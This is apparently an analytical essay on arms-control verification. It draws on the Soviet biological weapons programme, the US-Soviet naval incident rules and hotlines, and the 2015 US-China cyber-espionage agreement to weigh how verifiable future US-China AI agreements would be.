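Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed scientists who had worked in it. The programme dated from 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved an expansion that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics.

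A new organisation called Biopreparat ran much of this work. It was officially civilian, and the Soviet Union's real biotechnology industry, which made medicines and food supplements, gave it a believable cover. But it answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff, as Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history, puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

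The arsenal was less advanced than the research. It still consisted of ordinary strains, and the bombers that would have carried them could not reach any American state except Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the targets were Europe and China.

Part of the motive was domestic. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, apparently saw weapons as the quickest way to fund it. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, needed a reason to keep it going. Game theory usually treats a state as a single player, so it can miss a breach that begins with individuals seeking funding.

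### Why Soviet planners doubted the Americans

The United States let American and foreign journalists watch it dispose of its biological weapons. In August 1972 it also showed four Soviet officials a former weapons laboratory that it was turning into a cancer research centre. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial.

At mandatory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. The Soviets claimed that Washington had closed its military facilities but moved the work to universities and companies, which inspecting the empty facilities could not disprove. This closely resembled what the Soviet Union was doing through Biopreparat, and people who hide weapons work in civilian institutes may find it easy to believe that a rival does the same.

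It is hard to know how many Soviet leaders believed that the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known it had ended. But they did not necessarily tell the planners, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win funds.

American agencies made matters worse. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

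Leitenberg has given two different impressions of this deception's effect. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes his and Zilinskas's history as saying that it may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since the first claim is only about anthrax. His later conclusion relies mainly on interviews, because the Central Committee papers he could consult date from 1986 to 1992 and can hardly show what planners believed in 1971.

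### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

The Soviet account had some basis, since anthrax had long been common among livestock in the region and animals south of the city had caught it that spring. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Some of the American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible but wanted more evidence.

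Meselson's team got into the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. From these they assembled details of 66 people who died and 11 who survived (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*).

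Investigators knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and they mapped where each of the 66 had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther out on the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

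Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release. They had attended military reserve classes inside it, and the classes began on Monday, 2 April. Airport records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Bad meat would not explain why the cases lay along the wind's path, and the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the cloud could have contained anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram of spores.

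This is strong evidence of a leak, but it does not by itself prove a breach of the convention. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been working on a vaccine, which the convention allows, and Meselson and colleagues did not establish what the facility was doing or what caused the release. Later testimony partly answered these questions. According to Zilinskas, the main job of the institute at Compound 19 was to mass-produce germs for weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

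### Attempts to add inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, exposed the secret programme when he fled to Britain in 1989, about 14 years after the convention took effect. In the repeated-game example, a government that values each year at 90 percent of the one before gains by cheating if it can hide the cheating for that long.

The Soviet Union also faced little punishment once the programme was discovered. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew of it while he was denying it. The two Western governments wanted his cooperation on Germany and nuclear weapons, which probably limited how hard they pushed.

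President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a statement meant to open Russia's military biological sites to visits, which began the Trilateral Process. Russian negotiators stalled from 1993 to 1996, and the talks ended. Western aid programmes got foreigners into the former Biopreparat sites, where they could see that the work had become civilian. But the three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

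A wider group of countries spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but here American drug companies had secrets to protect as well as the government. The Soviet case partly supports the American objection. A visitor to a vaccine plant might have seen nothing illegal, though factories built to produce thousands of tons of germs would have been harder to explain.

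The convention's members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening it. By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Any state can still block the whole text, so the talks are further from success than that figure suggests. The draft would create bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, but it would mainly lead to more talks on verification. Delegates still disagreed about whether any verification arrangements could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes deep disagreement over export controls on biological materials and technology.

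The group's last session opened on 7 December. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. A review conference in 2027 will consider whatever the group can agree on.

### What made the cheating hard to see

Germ weapons can be made in a small space with ordinary-looking equipment. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that negotiators once considered restricting breweries, because the equipment that brews beer can also grow germs. Compound 19, by contrast, was large, with apartment blocks for about 5,000 people. American agencies knew where it was but could not tell from outside what its staff were making.

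Even a visitor might not have recognised the Soviet weapons work, because it went on side by side with defensive research, often in the same institutes. Scientists testing a vaccine have to grow dangerous germs and expose animals to them, and weapons designers do much the same. The two kinds of work differ mostly in the quantity of germs, the means of delivery and the intent.

The American exception for defensive research raised the same problem for Russia. In the late 1990s, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a Pentagon project assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. American officials said both projects were defensive and legal, but a Russian analyst with no access to them would have had good reason to wonder whether that was true.

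### Whether the ban still mattered

CBW Events argues that the convention deserves some credit because biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared. States also stopped treating them as a normal part of an arsenal. Even the Soviet Union hid its programme, and a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. In 1986 Soviet leaders began to discuss destroying their stockpile, though they meant to keep the rest of the programme.

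A sceptic can explain much of this without the treaty. Germ weapons act slowly and unpredictably and may infect the attacker's own side, so most governments may never have wanted them. Nixon gave them up largely for these reasons. The treaty and the weapons' drawbacks probably both mattered, but their effects are hard to separate because no comparable group of states lived without the ban. The convention made it harder for governments to build such weapons openly, but it had much less effect on a government that was willing to lie.

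### Which AI activities would be as easy to hide

Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city, so an outsider can find such a site far more easily than a germ laboratory. But knowing where a site is does not reveal what its owners are doing there, as American agencies found with Compound 19.

Running or modifying a finished model is much closer to the biological case. Both can take a small fraction of the computing power used in training, so neither needs a large building. A team that tests a model's ability to attack computer networks may be preparing a defence or an attack, and its equipment would look the same either way. A ban on using AI to develop certain weapons, or on removing a model's safeguards, could therefore fail as the 1972 convention did. A limit on very large training runs has a better chance of working,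 at least until developers can reach the same capabilities with far less computing power.

Suspicion over AI could also lead China to doubt American intentions on biological weapons. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *Trump-Xi Summit* that China may see American efforts to keep it out of advanced AI as a threat, whatever assurances Washington gives. NTI offers no evidence that Chinese officials think this way, but Soviet planners reached similar conclusions on weaker grounds.

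Lewis is pessimistic about any agreement on AI. He thinks China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development, and he warns that China may enter talks mainly to slow the United States. He writes that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons and left out its own.

Governments also want advanced AI more than they wanted germ weapons. The United States could give up germ weapons and lose little. Neither Washington nor Beijing would say the same of advanced AI, so a country that successfully cheated on an AI agreement would gain more than the Soviet Union did. But the other country could still respond by cheating too, and unlike the United States after 1969, it would probably be willing to.

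## Rules for naval encounters and crisis hotlines

When a ship or aircraft breaks rules about how to behave in an encounter, the other side detects the breach within seconds because it is there to see it. An American aircraft carrier's crew can see a destroyer cut across its bows, whereas the Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons factories for most of two decades. The United States and the Soviet Union signed rules of this kind on 25 May 1972, the day before SALT I, and neither gave up any ships. They had opened a direct line between their capitals in 1963. The United States and China later made similar arrangements, with much less success.

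### Collisions and mock attacks

More than a hundred American and Soviet aviators died in clashes between 1945 and 1960, according to the naval historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). In the 1960s, confrontations spread to the sea, which Winkler links to the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade in which Soviet and American ships deliberately bumped one another, aircraft flew low over decks, and forces rehearsed attacks on ships whose crews could not be sure the attacks were only rehearsals. In May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the destroyer was trying to keep them away from an American carrier. A year later, a Soviet bomber made several close passes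 at another carrier, the USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this to practical discussion away from politics.

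### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement required

The agreement told both navies to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and added several of its own:

- Ships near each other stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and do not disrupt the other side's formations.
- A ship spying on another keeps a safe distance and does not hamper its movements.
- Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks, and ships do not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges.
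- Everyone keeps clear of ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling.
- Pilots approach with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships.
- Each side announces dangerous activities on the high seas in advance.

The agreement let both fleets keep following and watching each other. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so the text left much to captains' judgement. It also did little about submerged submarines. In March 1984, a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in the Sea of Japan.

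### The yearly review

Each navy took its complaints to the other's naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy abroad. Delegations from the two navies also met every year to review the incidents, alternating between the two countries. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told his team not to boast or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. When the Soviet admiral asked where his lost luggage was, Weinel joked that the Americans had not finished searching it. The admiral later praised Weinel's honesty to others. The meeting led to a protocol that extended protection to merchant ships.

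The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan strained the arrangement. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans went but skipped the lavish social events, and their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the navy had not invaded Afghanistan (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

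After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. John Lehman, the navy secretary, had said earlier that year that the Soviets ended practices after Americans raised them at the reviews, and that the Americans had in turn changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. These accounts come mostly from American officers who valued the agreement, but they describe specific changes after complaints, as one would expect if reciprocity was working.

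One American delegate thought the Soviet navy cared about the agreement partly for the prestige of dealing directly with the U.S. Navy. That gave the people who ran the channel their own reason to protect it. The two navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

### How much the rules explain

Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, according to Pedrozo, who cites a retired American admiral. The figures are too round to be treated as precise, and they depend on what navies choose to report.

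The general thaw in relations is a better rival explanation for the sudden fall in incidents after 1972 than spy satellites are. Leaders who were signing arms agreements had good reason to tell their captains to avoid confrontations. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum notes that air incidents fell sharply once American satellites were working, presumably because fewer pilots had to fly near Soviet territory. But those satellites were already in use in the early 1960s, so they can hardly explain a sudden fall a decade later.

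In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, yet Pedrozo reports no serious incidents. The thaw cannot easily explain that, and the agreement outlived the thaw by decades. Probably the thaw and the rules both mattered, and the rules mattered more once relations soured.

The naval rules did not help where the two governments disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea. The Americans claimed a right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful transit through another state's coastal waters. But the agreement applied only to the high seas, as a review from Air University, a US Air Force institution, explains. The two governments settled the legal question separately in 1989.

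### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. It opened that August, and operators tested it every hour. The line carried typed messages because leaders speaking through interpreters in a crisis could easily misunderstand each other.

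The American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. The line ended in the Pentagon and still had to be connected to the White House. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that an officer rang him on the first morning to ask what to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that American carrier aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet and could have mistaken the flight for a sign that the United States was entering the war. No one can know whether they would have, but the message took little effort to send and could have prevented a very serious error.

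The hotline also carried threats. Two days later Kosygin warned of military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to tell President Carter that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in, but Carter did not believe him. A hotline delivers messages quickly, but the recipient still has to decide whether they are true.

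### The US–China agreements

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up regular talks on safety at sea but, unlike the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, contained no rules for encounters.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days. In the first hours, the American ambassador had trouble getting senior Chinese officials to take his calls. Diplomats negotiated the crew's release, and the special meeting under the 1998 agreement did not take place until September.

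Some American officers and scholars wanted a full copy of the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo, a navy lawyer who had worked on the 1998 one, opposed this. He argued that it would treat China's navy as an equal, which he thought it clearly was not, and that international collision rules already covered the problem. The first argument is weaker now. He counted 11 American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones, but China now has three.

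His point about who does the harassing is much better. In March 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag a cable that the USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the American ship. Two months later fishing boats came within 90 feet of another American ship. A navy-to-navy agreement doesn't cover cargo ships or fishing boats. Rules on AI would have the same gap if they bound government agencies but not the companies or hackers working for them.

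In November 2014 the two defence ministries nevertheless agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships, and added rules for aircraft in 2015.

| | US–Soviet, 1972 | US–China, 1998 | US–China, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules for encounters** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Legally binding** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Handling of complaints** | Naval attachés and a yearly review | Regular meetings | The meetings set up in 1998 |

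The rules did not prevent a surge in dangerous encounters. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported far fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. The text of the rules had not changed, so orders from the top seem to have caused the drop.

### The Chinese objection

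Chinese officials and scholars argue that encounters happen because American forces come so close to China, and that rules making these approaches safer encourage more of them. They sometimes compare the rules to a seat belt for a speeding driver. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why the incidents all took place near China and advised other countries to "mind your own business". Qin Gang similarly complained that guardrails would require China to put up with provocation quietly.

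The United States replies that international law lets any country's forces operate beyond 12 nautical miles from a coast, and that its patrols will continue with or without safety rules. It attributes the danger to how Chinese pilots and captains respond. China claims a right to restrict foreign military surveillance out to 200 nautical miles, though it has sent its own spy ship within that distance of Hawaii.

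The Chinese case is weak as an argument about accidents. If safety rules cut the risk of each encounter by 60 percent, as the rough figures for 1972 suggest, the United States would have to make two and a half times as many patrols before incidents returned to their old level.

China mainly objects to the American patrols near its coast themselves, and the risk of a collision is one of its few ways to discourage them. The American and Soviet fleets followed each other all over the world, so both gained from the 1972 rules for encounters at sea. Chinese warships seldom patrol off California, so rules for encounters near China mostly restrain Chinese crews. China's interest in such rules should grow as its navy operates farther from home. China could object to an AI rule for the same reason if the rule made American development safer without slowing it.

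### Unanswered calls and the talks of 2026

China has repeatedly cut off military contacts to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of talks in August 2022, including those under the 1998 agreement, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, although a secure telephone link between the two ministries had existed since 2008. It later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

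Contacts resumed after the November 2023 summit, and the two defence chiefs spoke in April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). By November 2024, China's minister was again declining a meeting (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

At the Washington summit of September 2026, the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, alongside the new channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they were to sign a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible". Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that officials met there on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels.

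Progress has been slow, and this time China may not be the main cause. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that divisions inside the Trump administration were holding up the memorandum. The two sides had hoped to finish it before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) mentions no signing there, only an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. The older maritime talks are going better. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027.

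### Getting someone to answer

The 1972 agreement sent complaints through naval attachés, who knew whom to call and could do so without a conversation between presidents. The November 2026 talks in Washington were between a Pentagon director and a Chinese senior colonel. People at that level can maintain a channel, but they need a quick route to someone with authority to act. McNamara's confusion in 1967 suggests that governments should work out that route in advance.

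It also helps to agree in advance on which events require a call. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain events, including an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and signs of interference with missile-warning systems. An official who must report a listed event does not have to decide first whether calling would look weak. An AI incident channel would need a similar list, but the list would be harder to write because a government may not know for days whether an AI system caused a cyberattack.

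Regular use of a hotline shows whether anyone will answer it. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room a couple of times. Hourly test messages would have exposed that problem long before a crisis.

None of this will make a leader answer a call they would rather refuse. China's government refused the balloon call because it saw more value in doing so than in answering, and Chinese officers are unlikely to speak for their country in a crisis without political approval. The American navy was tempted to skip its own talks in 1980, but went to Moscow because a lawyer persuaded his superiors that they would lose their best chance to complain if they stayed away. China may answer more readily when it needs information that only Washington has, for example if an American AI system were loose in Chinese networks.

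## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber espionage

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack into companies to steal secrets for the benefit of its own firms. The agreement did not cover other kinds of spying. The victim of a hack may not notice for years and may never be certain who did it, whereas a ship's crew can see who nearly hit them. In this respect, an agreement on AI would be more like the 2015 agreement than the naval rules.

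### Spying for profit and spying for the state

American officials accepted that governments spy on one another. They considered it ordinary espionage to steal the plans of a foreign fighter aircraft to learn its weaknesses, but theft to steal a company's designs for a competitor. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the American government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain".

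China denied stealing trade secrets and did not accept the distinction between commercial cybertheft and hacking governments. In Seattle, days before the summit, Xi said that commercial cybertheft and hacking against government networks were both crimes. On that view, the United States had no grounds to complain, because Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had revealed in 2013 how extensively American agencies hacked other countries.

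The American distinction between spying to help companies and spying to serve the state also suited American conditions. China's government owns many of the country's largest companies, so an official in Beijing might see little difference between the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015), the summit pledge appeared to be the first time China had accepted the distinction.

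### Charges and threatened sanctions

In February 2013 Mandiant, a security company that later became part of FireEye, published a report tracing years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. These were the first criminal charges against state hackers for commercial espionage. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the 31 counts concerned five companies and a trade union.

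Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole pipe designs from the nuclear company Westinghouse in 2010, while it was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade case against Chinese competitors. The officers were in China, beyond the reach of an American court. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

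Obama then prepared sanctions, which could hurt people who never left China. In April 2015 he signed an order that let the government freeze the property of anyone involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By late summer, newspapers reported that his administration was drawing up sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders that the measures would put "significant strains" on the relationship if China did not address the problem.

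Obama repeated the threat on the day of the deal. With Xi beside him, he asked, "Are words followed by action?", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015).

### What the two governments promised

The two governments issued no joint statement on cyber matters. Each published the same negotiated points separately:

- Neither government will conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantage to companies or commercial sectors".
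- Each will respond promptly when the other asks for information or help about malicious cyber activity.
- Senior officials will meet twice a year to review those responses, with a hotline for disputes.
- A group of senior experts will discuss wider norms for how states behave in cyberspace.

These points included no inspections or penalties. At the news conference, Xi described the pledge more broadly than the written text did. Through an interpreter, he said both governments would refrain from "online theft of intellectual properties", without mentioning who would benefit.

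The first ministerial meeting took place in Washington that December. According to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the two sides agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how quickly to answer it. They held a practice exercise in April 2016 and planned to test the hotline before September, as The Diplomat's *China-US talks on cybercrime* (2016) reported. According to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), the hotline was running by the third meeting, in December 2016, where officials repeated the pledge and planned to keep a status report on shared cases.

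This gave each side a regular way to ask about a suspected breach. But China's delegation in 2015 included the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, which American prosecutors later linked to hacking. Answering some requests honestly might have required the ministry to disclose its own involvement.

### Counting break-ins

The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It drew on its investigations, the customer networks it monitored and data from its security products. It counted only successful intrusions and found 262, of which 182 were on American networks and 80 were in 25 other countries.

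FireEye found more than 70 compromises in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The number dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

These figures probably exaggerate the fall. The monthly chart shows compromises that were active in each month, and victims often discover hackers long after the break-in. A report published in June 2016 would therefore have missed some of that spring's break-ins. FireEye also saw mainly what happened to its customers. But FireEye sells protection against hackers and has little reason to play down the threat, which makes its finding of a large decline more believable.

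Several explanations could account for the decline, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **China kept its promise** | Break-ins fell further just before the summit and stayed low | The fall began over a year earlier and included public bodies, which the pledge did not protect |
| **Xi reorganised the army** | He was bringing scattered cyber units under central control | The main restructuring came at the end of 2015 |
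| **Xi's anti-corruption drive stopped hackers from working for private gain** | The campaign was under way by 2013 and targeted misuse of state resources | Prosecutors said Unit 61398 itself assigned an officer to work for a state-owned company |
| **Hackers became harder to detect** | One group replaced its exposed tools with some that resisted detection | FireEye saw no coordinated change, and another group kept the same tools until June 2016 |

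FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure together, and treated the agreement as one event in a longer change. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, cited the embarrassment of the 2013 report and the charges that followed, according to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber-espionage plummets in the US*. The timing fits his explanation fairly well, since the month with more than 70 compromises came just before the charges. One group that had broken into many American organisations until 2014 apparently stopped doing so, but kept hacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. A general reorganisation would not obviously explain why it spared the United States.

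### From the truce to the trade war

The agreement at first survived the change of American president. In October 2017, officials of the new Trump administration met their Chinese counterparts and said that the documents agreed since 2015 "remain valid" (Federal Times, *Trump admin, China reaffirm commitment to 2015 cyber agreement*, 2017). Zhao (2017) similarly reported in the state-owned China Daily that the two sides had reassured each other about the pledge (*Cybersecurity talks ramp up, show promise*).

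Five months later, Trump ordered action on tariffs against China. His memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) listed hacking of American companies as the last of four complaints about Chinese trade practices. The US Trade Representative's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* estimated the damage at $50 billion a year. That estimate covered all four complaints, including those about technology licensing and Chinese purchases of American companies, so it does not show how much hacking alone cost.

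In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, as members of the hacking group APT10. The Department of Justice said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin. The group allegedly broke into companies that store and manage data for other businesses, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the pair took data from at least 45 American technology companies and government agencies, with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory among the targets.

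Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged thefts violated the 2015 commitment and that China "may not intend to live up to its promises". By then American officials were citing the agreement mainly as a promise that China had broken. Chinese officials had called it a success. Guo Shengkun, the minister who led their side of the talks, said in 2016 that the meetings had produced "tangible results", according to the Chinese State Council's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime*. The agreed points set no end date or procedure for leaving, so neither government had to say whether they still applied.

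### Whether China ever complied

People who think the agreement worked for a time have evidence besides FireEye's chart. FireEye saw only 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, while it had been tracking 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its word. The early start of the decline weakens their view less than it seems to, because China could have begun to give way when the charges and threats arrived, then signed a pledge to do what it was already doing. In that case the pressure caused both the decline and the agreement.

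The opposing case starts with intrusions after the signing. One group installed hidden access at an American aerospace company in September and October 2015. Another gathered files on navigation software inside an American technology company in the months up to March 2016. Prosecutors dated APT10's campaigns from 2006 to 2018, with no pause for the agreement. APT10's methods also make a count of break-ins misleading. One break-in at a company that manages other firms' data can expose dozens of clients, so theft could have continued while the number of break-ins fell.

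The sceptics are probably right that China never stopped altogether. But some of the break-ins they cite are weak evidence that China broke the agreement, since FireEye often saw hackers enter a network without seeing any data leave. Concealment alone is unlikely to explain the large fall in hacking, because FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups operated. Most likely, American pressure reduced the hacking for two or three years from mid-2014, and the agreement itself reduced it a little further.

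### Attribution as verification

Attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack, was the way to check compliance with the agreement, as satellites and inspectors are in arms control. FireEye writes that it never gets a "smoking gun". It compares the tools that hackers use, the hours they work, the language settings in their software and the kinds of data they take. Hackers could plant any of these clues to frame someone else, though FireEye thinks careless mistakes often expose such attempts.

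To prove a breach of the 2015 pledge, the accuser has to discover the intrusion, trace it to a group in China, show that the government ordered or knowingly supported it, and show that its purpose was commercial. If each step independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, the accuser can prove about 41 percent of breaches. Proving the government's role is particularly hard because, as FireEye explains, Chinese hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, whose interests sometimes coincide with the state's.

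Yet 41 percent would be more than enough in the repeated-game example, where a one-in-three chance of being caught and losing all future cooperation deterred even a fairly impatient government. Imperfect attribution was therefore probably not the agreement's main weakness. Attribution was also slow, since the charges over Westinghouse's designs came four years after the alleged theft, but investigators may have known who was responsible long before they said so publicly.

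### Punishment without retaliation in kind

The United States said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it had no restraint of its own to lift if China cheated and had to threaten something else. The rule was one-sided in practice because China was giving up an activity that the United States claimed it had never engaged in. In return, China mainly got relief from sanctions and a smoother summit.

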